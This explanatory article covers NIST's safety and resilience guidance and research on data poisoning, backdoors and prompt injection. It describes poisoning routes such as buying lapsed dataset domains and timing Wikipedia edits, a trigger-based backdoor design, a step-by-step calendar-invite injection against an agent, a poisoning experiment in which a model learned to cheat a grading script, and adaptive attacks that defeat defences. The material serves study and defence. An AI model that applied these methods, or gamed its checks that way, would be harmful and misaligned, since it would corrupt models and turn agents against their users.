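# Safety and resilience of AI systems against data poisoning, prompt injection and unforeseen edge cases

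## What NIST asks of a safe, secure and resilient AI system

Under the safety and resilience principle, an AI system should not endanger people, should withstand attack, and should keep working or fail gracefully when something unexpected happens. The principle combines two of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, "safe" and "secure and resilient", in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The other five concern validity and reliability, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness.

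Three hazards make the principle hard to meet. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In prompt injection, an attacker uses text to make a language model follow their instructions, often by placing it in a web page or email that the model reads for someone else. Edge cases are rare inputs or situations that a system's designers did not plan or test for, and they can cause harm without an attacker.

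### NIST's definitions

The framework's chapter on the seven characteristics, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), takes its definition of safety from an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. A safe system does not, under "defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Someone has to specify those conditions, so a system can fully meet the definition and still injure someone in a situation that nobody specified.

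NIST calls an AI system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, or if it can keep its functions and structure through such changes and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". For example, a lift that loses power can no longer carry passengers between floors, but it is resilient in this sense if it stops at the nearest floor and opens its doors.

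NIST considers an AI system secure if it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. These long-standing computer security terms mean that outsiders cannot read or alter protected information, or stop the system from running. The definition fits language models only loosely, because an attacker can hide instructions in an email without breaking into anything. Anyone may send an email, and the software that reads it has its owner's permission to do so.

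NIST describes security and resilience as "related but distinct". Resilience is the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event, whatever the cause. Security includes resilience and adds ways to avoid, protect against, respond to and recover from attacks. The framework's definitions of resilience are slightly inconsistent, because a system that shuts itself down safely and stays down would meet the definition in the previous paragraph of the framework but not this one. The difference can matter in practice. A hospital may accept a faulty scheduling program switching itself off, but it is much less likely to accept this from a ventilator.

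NIST puts robustness, the word that researchers use most, under "valid and reliable" rather than "safe" or "secure and resilient". It defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including unanticipated uses. A robust system should also minimize potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. NIST adds that accuracy and robustness can be in tension, so improving one may reduce the other.

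### How a model works and where each hazard enters

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, often billions. Developers set these numbers by training the model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. The model predicts each word from the words before it, and after every batch of text the developers adjust the numbers slightly so that the correct words would have scored higher. They then fine-tune the model in a shorter round of training, using selected example conversations and ratings of its answers to make it follow instructions and refuse certain requests. An image classifier that recognises road signs for a car is trained similarly, on labelled pictures instead of text.

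Data poisoning attacks a model through its training data. For example, suppose an email provider's spam filter learns from the messages that customers mark as "not spam". A spammer opens a few hundred accounts, sends them advertisements and marks every one as "not spam". After the next round of training, the filter may let those advertisements through to everybody, even though the spammer never had access to the provider's computers. A more selective version of the attack plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as an odd phrase.

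Once training ends, the model's parameters usually stay fixed, and people use the model by prompting it. The software around the model combines standing instructions from the company that runs the service, the user's request, and any emails, web pages or files the request concerns into one long text. The model then generates a continuation of this text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can send, buy, delete or run things. If the model outputs a command to search a mailbox, for example, ordinary code runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

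Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data as a single piece of text. Suppose someone asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one of them contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. The user can't see the instruction, but the model receives it along with the genuine request and may send the statement if it has permission to send email. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported NIST's explanation that attackers exploit a lack of separation between channels to slip instructions in with the data. The email example is indirect prompt injection, because the instructions reach the model through material it reads for the user. In direct prompt injection, attackers type the instructions themselves. When users do this to get a model to break its developer's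 rules, it is usually called a jailbreak.

Edge cases also appear during use, but they stem from gaps in the training data. Suppose a car's vision system learned to recognise stop signs from photographs of signs on posts. If the car then follows a road crew's truck carrying an upright stop sign, it may brake hard on a motorway. Nobody intended harm, and the classifier correctly identified the stop sign. A related problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Roads, slang and medical equipment all change after training ends. NIST lists such changes among the reasons AI risks differ from those of ordinary software, noting that the data can change "significantly and unexpectedly", with effects that are hard to understand.

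### When prompt injection entered NIST's documents

NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the passage on security reflects research from the years before. The common concerns it names are adversarial examples, data poisoning, and the theft of models, training data or other intellectual property through the interfaces people use to access a system. It does not mention prompt injection. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misread it, such as an altered stop sign that a vision system takes for a speed limit sign.

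The omission lasted about a year, until *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) set out a NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in January 2024. By March, Swaney (2024) had relayed NIST's account of indirect prompt injection on the website Security Intelligence. In this attack, the attacker supplies a source that the model will take in, such as a PDF, a web page or an audio file. On 26 July 2024, NIST released a supplement to the framework itself, the generative AI profile (*NIST AI 600-1*). It covers data poisoning and both direct and indirect prompt injection, but not agents.

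The next edition of the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), came out in March 2025 and covers the subject more fully. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most of these are parts of a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, control and resources. The report lists indirect prompt injection as a threat because it can stop a system from working, corrupt its output or leak private information. The section on agent security fits on one page of the report, which has more than 100 pages.

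That taxonomy does not cover edge cases without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues state that design and implementation flaws which cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use" are beyond their scope. NIST therefore offers organisations a detailed catalogue of attacks and countermeasures for poisoning and injection, but only the 2023 framework's general language on robustness and safe failure for cases like the truck with the stop sign.

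Agents became the main subject in the draft successor, SP 2400-102, which Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues (2026) published on 9 November 2026 under the same title as the earlier editions. NIST (2026) described the draft as "focused on attacks on Agentic SI Systems", with a separate index for such attacks, and invited comments until 18 December. "SI" stands for super intelligence. Giella (2026) reported that President Trump issued an executive order in September 2026 directing all federal departments and agencies to write "SI" or "superintelligence" in place of "AI". NIST's documents from that autumn follow the order, and its general web page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*. In these documents the term covers the same systems that NIST used to call AI, although elsewhere it usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

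### What the framework asks of an organisation

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and breaks each into numbered outcomes. Outcome 2.6 of the measure function in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) covers safety. The organisation should regularly evaluate its system for safety risks, demonstrate that the system is safe, and keep the remaining risk within its own tolerance. It should also show that the system can fail safely, "particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". Its safety metrics should reflect reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring, and how fast people respond when the system fails.

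The clause on knowledge limits is the closest NIST comes to a rule for edge cases. NIST also asks the organisation to document those limits (MAP 2.2) and how far the system's performance carries over to conditions outside those it was developed in (MEASURE 2.5). A delivery robot that stops and calls an operator when its cameras ice over would satisfy the clause. But something has to detect that the limit has been passed, and a model can present a wrong answer exactly as it would a right one. In its discussion of robustness, NIST notes that people may need to step in when a system cannot detect or correct its own errors. Its practical measures for safety also include rigorous simulation, testing in the field of use, and the ability to shut down or modify a system.

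MEASURE 2.7 covers security and resilience in a single sentence, under which the organisation evaluates and documents both. This is weaker than MEASURE 2.6, which requires a demonstration that the system is safe. An organisation could meet the letter of 2.7 by documenting that its system is insecure. GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency plans in case high-risk data or AI systems from third parties fail, which is relevant to poisoning because much training data comes from outside the organisation. MEASURE 2.4 calls for monitoring while the system is in operation. Testing once before release would not satisfy these provisions, and NIST (2026) has since published a mathematical argument that no fixed set of guardrails is sufficient.

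NIST offers the *AI Risk Management Framework* for voluntary use, and Vassilev and colleagues likewise note in the 2025 taxonomy that their guidance has no force of law. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own acceptable level of risk, subject to applicable laws and sector rules, because tolerable risk depends heavily on the use. It also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because an organisation cannot prevent every failure and may waste scarce resources trying. This flexibility is reasonable in a document meant for hospitals, banks and games companies alike. However, "safe" in MEASURE 2.6 therefore means within a limit that the organisation may have chosen for itself, so two companies with identical products and test results could reach opposite conclusions about safety.

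The framework is also under revision. NIST had planned a formal review by 2028, but the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to revise the text sooner. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now carries a note that the revision involves removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these topics bears on the definitions of safety, security or resilience. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as future work, along with guidelines on agent security, and in August its website still described the new version as in progress.

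Several narrower documents are appearing in the meantime. The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers, among other things, how organisations should secure the components of their AI systems. The recovery side of resilience has had less attention. In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people to discuss how to handle both attacks on AI systems and harm from malfunctions. The resulting report, announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), lists updating the agency's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents as future work.

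Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is the binding counterpart to NIST's guidance. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names data poisoning among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. The EU has postponed its application from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

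### Average and worst-case performance

To demonstrate that a system is safe or secure, an organisation needs to measure its performance, either on average or in the worst case. Average performance is how well the system does across a set of typical inputs. NIST's advice on accuracy suggests this measure, since it says test sets should represent the conditions of expected use. Worst-case performance is how well the system does on the most damaging input within a stated set of possible inputs.

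A system's failure rate under attack can be far higher than its failure rate in ordinary use. For example, an email assistant might mishandle one ordinary message in a thousand. A user who receives 50 such messages a day would see an error about once every three weeks, which many people would accept. But an attacker who finds a wording that reliably triggers the error can send it to every user. The assistant would then mishandle close to 100 percent of the attacker's messages, even though its average error rate on ordinary mail had not changed.

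Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's goal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent after a hundred attempts and more than 99 percent after five hundred. Whether a rate of 1 percent is good therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and how much harm a single success does to the victim.

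Real attackers also learn from their failures, and the formula leaves this out. In a static attack, the tester prepares the attack in advance and runs it unchanged. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the particular defence and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests leading models, built an automated system that searches for effective attacks on agents and measures how much effort it takes to exploit each model. NIST said in its March briefing that it did this because security benchmarks often overestimate how well models hold up against adaptive attackers.

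A backdoor planted through poisoned training data creates the same gap between average and worst-case performance. The model may answer every ordinary test question correctly but fail on any input that contains the trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to include it by accident.

For edge cases the average failure rate does matter, because no one is steering the system towards its weak points and the harm depends on how often it fails in normal use. But tests of ordinary size seldom reveal rare failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. Those trials must resemble the conditions the system will actually meet, so if the conditions change, the tester has to start again.

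## Experiments on data poisoning

An attacker plants examples in the training data that each pair the same feature, such as a rare phrase or a medical topic, with the behaviour the attacker wants. The training software works as designed, and the model learns from these examples as it does from all the other data, so it comes to link the feature with the behaviour.

A backdoor barely affects a model's scores because ordinary test questions rarely contain the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) compared a language model with and without a backdoor on eight standard benchmarks, and the scores differed by at most one percentage point.

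Some attackers may want to make a model worse at everything, for example by mislabelling much of its data. This takes a lot of bad data and is hard to do unnoticed, because it lowers the model's test scores. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues noted in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that neural networks tolerate large amounts of random error, but a tiny number of well-chosen examples can cause particular mistakes. An attacker could plant false articles about one drug and leave the rest of the data alone, and anyone who asks the model about that drug may then get a false answer. A backdoor gives the attacker more control, because the model gives the false answer only when the prompt contains a trigger the attacker chose.

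The trigger can also be a style of writing. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned small versions of Llama, Meta's openly available model, on data that included prompts in African American Vernacular English paired with toxic replies. When these examples made up 1 percent of the data, the smaller model's replies to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its replies to the same prompts in Standard American English changed little. Ordinary users would set off this backdoor without knowing about the attack.

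### How outsiders can reach training data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could alter the web datasets that developers use in practice, and found two ways to do it.

One way to poison training data is to buy expired domain names that an image dataset links to. Many image datasets are too large or too legally risky to publish as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures from the original sites. Some site owners eventually stop paying for their domain names, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned pictures, for $60 a year.

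The researchers bought a few lapsed domains for each dataset to see whether people still downloaded from them. They served only error messages and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of it, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. A similar attack made an image safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90 percent of the time.

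Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order over nearly a day. An attacker could therefore edit an article shortly before the software copies it. Volunteers might undo the edit within the hour, but the snapshot would keep it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English articles this way. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2 percent and the maximum was 25.3 percent. They expect that blocked accounts and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below these numbers.

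They also looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains to poison image datasets, and found none in the two they checked. However, attackers have poisoned some live systems that learn from their users.

### A near-constant number of documents

Until 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. For example, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let their simulated attacker poison 0.1 percent of it. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed percentage has to poison more text as models grow. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage.

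The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. The two smallest models were also trained on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean data. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

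The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in several hundred random tokens, so a model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, said it chose gibberish because researchers can measure it directly in a pretrained model. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

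Souly and colleagues measured the success of an attack by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of N tokens to which a model assigns the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as if each token were drawn from 50 equally likely options. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had visibly degraded by then.

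With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed on every model. With 250, it succeeded at all four model sizes. In Anthropic's charts, perplexity had risen by about 240 for the smallest model and more than 400 for the others by the end of training. With 500 documents, the curves for the four sizes nearly coincided.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The last column of the table shows how many documents of this length an attacker would need to reach the 0.1 percent of training data that Zhang and colleagues assumed.

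| Model size | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Because the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and not their share of the training data, developers gain no protection by training on more text, and a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents. Anthropic nevertheless thinks the finding helps defenders more than attackers. It argues that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting a page into the training data at all, and that someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. This is a fair point about web pages in general, but the work on Wikipedia suggests that access is sometimes easy. Souly and colleagues calculate that poisoning 6.5 percent of Wikipedia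 would affect about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used open dataset for language models.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, but the success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack required somewhat more examples when many of them were in the same batch, possibly because the model then received fewer separate updates from the poisoned data.

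The researchers then continued training on only clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100 percent, but the speed differed between models that had started out equally compromised. The researchers had too few cases to explain the difference.

The backdoors tested produced gibberish or a change of language, which are simple behaviours. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety rules. A 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, so the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant for the largest models. These pretraining experiments also did not show that a backdoor would survive safety training before release.

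### False medical claims

In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular open training dataset, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team is based, replacing as little as 0.001 percent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medically harmful answers.

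The most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, even though this attack targets a topic and needs no secret trigger. A benchmark can miss this kind of damage if its questions cover other topics, or if it scores only multiple-choice answers and not the advice a model writes in free text.

The team also showed how an attacker could hide false articles in the code of a web page, where data-collection software would find them but human readers would not. One example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthetic. The result is a percentage for one dataset, so it does not show whether harmful medical claims also need only a constant number of documents.

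### Poisoning during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers often get them from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the formula that best fitted these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grew with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is almost no growth.

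*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports similar numbers. The researchers fine-tuned several models of up to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2 percent) was enough for the attack to succeed on more than 90 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the success rate stayed near zero.

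Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the poison, whereas it made little difference in all of the experiments above. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael; the lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

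Lists of numbers can pass on a language through an odd effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from the output of another copy of itself even when that output looks unrelated. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always appear together, so training could link German to either. Training tends to link German to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the effect then stays hidden in ordinary conversation because nobody is asking for numbers. The clean lists prevent this because they contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

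Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The fraction L of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison except for the trigger and trait. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76 percent, while unrelated ones leave it at 3 percent. The model is only a hypothesis, and it cannot explain why a large enough amount of poison sometimes works without any clean data.

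The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks under standing instructions to do whatever passed the grading script. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent of the time under the same instructions, up from 4.3 percent before training. When 80 percent of the training examples were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. The rate under normal instructions stayed at 4.5 percent, so a developer who tested the model only under those instructions would have missed the problem.

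These experiments used small models, and the clean data usually had to resemble the poison closely. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened an attack. The near-constant count therefore applies to particular attacks rather than to poisoning in general. The *Homeopathic Learning* result matters most to developers who buy data from several suppliers. A batch from one supplier could pass every test when the developer trains on it alone, but create a backdoor when combined with the other data.

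### Checksums and delayed snapshots

The simplest defence is to check that data has not changed since someone trustworthy collected it. A dataset's maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if even one pixel does. The downloader's software computes the code again and discards any picture that does not match. This stops an attacker who buys a lapsed domain after the maintainer has computed the hashes. The maintainers of six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted this defence, but three newer datasets were released without it.

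Rejecting every picture whose hash has changed discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the rest. A looser hash that ignores small changes would keep more pictures, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to match it. Hashes also don't protect against a picture or document that was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it.

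Carlini and colleagues proposed delaying each Wikipedia snapshot so that volunteers have time to remove vandalism. They estimated that volunteers would catch 50 percent of malicious edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5 percent of them from an attacker who makes one badly timed edit. Both measures are weaker for rarely visited articles and for languages with few moderators, and neither helps if an edit looks reasonable to reviewers.

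General web crawls are harder to protect, since nobody has a trusted original to compare them with. A developer could accept a claim or caption only if it appears on many independent websites. The attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would lose true information that only a few sites carry.

### Filtering the data and the output

Developers also screen training data for harmful or suspicious content. This kind of filter can probably spot documents that end in hundreds of random tokens easily, like those in the gibberish experiment. But poisoned examples need not look harmful. Clarke and colleagues kept only responses that were correctly formatted lists of whole numbers, and the German backdoor still worked. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI model with enough attempts could write training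 data that passed a screening monitor and still made a small research model misaligned. Souly and colleagues also cite a method from Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) that teaches a model a secret response without showing the prompt or the response in the training data.

Removing the feature that acts as a trigger is more effective, if the developer can identify it. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all their examples, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine versions of the experiment, including some where it had been above 90 percent. They suggest that developers could standardise templates and remove tags that identify the source before mixing data from different places, though they have not tested this as a defence. Developers can hardly remove a dialect, or a common name that the model must be able to process.

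Another option is to screen the model's output. Alber and colleagues built a fact-checker that compares a model's statements with a structured database of medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content from poisoned models. Its usefulness in a clinic would also depend on how often it flagged correct advice. It works only in fields where someone has already compiled reliable facts, so it could not detect the effects of poisoning in code or legal arguments.

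Some training methods provide a certificate that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a given output, without having to detect the poisoned examples.

### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

If poisoned data gets through, the developer can still search the trained model for a backdoor. Souly and colleagues describe several approaches: looking for strange phrases in the input, trying to reconstruct a trigger from the model's internal activity, rewording inputs so that a trigger no longer works, and comparing the model's parameters with those of clean models. Each has a known weakness. For instance, a filter for strange phrases raises false alarms because real users often type them, and rewording does not help if the trigger is the meaning of the text.

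Evidence is mixed on whether testers could find a backdoor by accident, using a phrase that resembles the trigger. In the cheating experiment by Clarke and colleagues, instructions similar to the trigger produced misaligned answers 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 5.0 percent for the untrained model and 15.7 percent for the exact trigger. A large enough test could detect the increase from 5.0 to 9.5 percent. But in a Llama model that Souly and colleagues tested, similar phrases activated the backdoor only 7 percent of the time, while the exact trigger made the model comply with 96 percent of harmful requests. In one of their pretraining experiments, similar phrases worked more often at first, but further training on clean data soon made the backdoor respond more specifically to the exact trigger. This would help an attacker who poisons data early in training, because the later clean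 data makes the backdoor harder to find.

Search also has a theoretical limit, since cryptographers have proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

### Retraining on clean data

Developers fine-tune models after pretraining, so a backdoor from poisoned web data is a practical threat only if it survives fine-tuning. Experimental results differ on how often backdoors survive.

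Souly and colleagues took the GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched to German and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30 percent. Similar training brought the rate almost to zero in a Pythia model that had learned its backdoor in pretraining. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, one clean round of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, also deactivated the backdoor created by the 90 poisoned refusals.

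Other backdoors have survived further training. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor that makes models output gibberish survived ordinary fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, whereas backdoors that bypass safety rules mostly did not. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, planted backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models that persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models. They inserted these backdoors through fine-tuning, so the result does not show whether backdoors from poisoned web data would also persist.

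*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) comes closest to reproducing a developer's full training process. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on web text mixed with poisoned documents. They then used clean example conversations, clean preference data and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoors survived all of this later training. This partly answers the question that Souly and colleagues left open about harmful behaviour and later training, although the models were again small.

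The disagreement may arise because clean training removes a backdoor when it covers the behaviour in question. Safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, which directly counteract a backdoor that makes the model comply. It does not cover a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a strange word, and ordinary training on typed commands may not counteract a malicious command that appears only in rare circumstances. The *Sleeper Agents* results do not fit this explanation neatly, because some of the safety training in that paper did target the unwanted behaviour.

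If the explanation is right, retraining works best for developers who already know what kind of backdoor they face. The researchers in these experiments knew the trigger, so they could test whether the backdoor was gone. A developer who does not know the trigger can only observe that the model behaves well without it, which was also true before retraining.

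## Experiments on prompt injection against models and filters

An attacker can attempt prompt injection just by putting text where the model will read it, without access to the training data. Even a model trained on clean data may follow the attacker's instructions.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack on websites, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or a search term, and a carelessly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can rule this out with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so the database never runs the entry as a command.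 Language models have no equivalent, because they receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens.

The surrounding software labels the parts of the model's input sequence, for example with markers that show where the user's message or a tool's result begins. But the model processes these markers as tokens too, and only its training determines how much they affect the output. Nothing guarantees that a sentence in an email will have less influence than a sentence from the user.

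### From planted text to unwanted action

AgentDojo, a benchmark that many of the experiments below use, gives an agent simulated email, calendar, chat, travel and bank accounts. In one of its scenarios, a user asks an assistant who is attending an event, and the attacker wants the assistant to send a friendly one-line email to a stranger. The attack could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker sends the user a calendar invitation. Its description includes a sentence that presents the friendly email as something the assistant has to do before it can share the guest list.
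2. The user asks who is coming, and the model outputs a command to open the calendar entry.
3. Ordinary code opens the entry and adds its full text to the sequence, including the attacker's sentence.
4. The software calls the model again. The sequence now contains one request from the user and one from the attacker. Training has made the model likely to carry out requests, especially those that seem to be part of the user's task, so it outputs a command to send the email.
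5. The code sends the email, because the assistant has permission to do so. The model then lists the guests, so the user gets a correct answer and may not notice anything wrong.

The email in this scenario is harmless, but an attacker could use the same steps to obtain the user's private messages. This is indirect prompt injection, which researchers usually credit to Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023). *DICE* (2026) summarises their finding that instructions in outside data could compromise applications built on language models.

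### Defences that rely on a model

Developers can try to prevent step 4 by changing the prompt, training the model differently, or having another model screen the text.

Changing the prompt is the easiest defense to apply. Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, marks which text is trusted and which comes from outside, and includes an instruction to treat them differently. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the model reads the request last. Both methods are based on the assumption that the model fails because the planted text distracts it from the user's task.

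Training methods aim to make the model rank instructions by their source. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, the instruction hierarchy, which gives the highest priority to system instructions, followed by those of the developer who built the application, the user, and finally the results of tools. The model trains on conversations in which these instructions conflict, and learns to follow the higher-ranking source. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, academic methods with a similar aim, fine-tune a model on examples containing planted instructions so that it learns to ignore them and do the user's task.

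A classifier is a separate, usually much smaller model that reads outside text before the main model does and scores how likely the text is to contain an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary emails, some of which legitimately contain instructions.

Some detectors instead run a hidden test. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction probably came from the outside text.

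### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) tested 12 of them, ten designed to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

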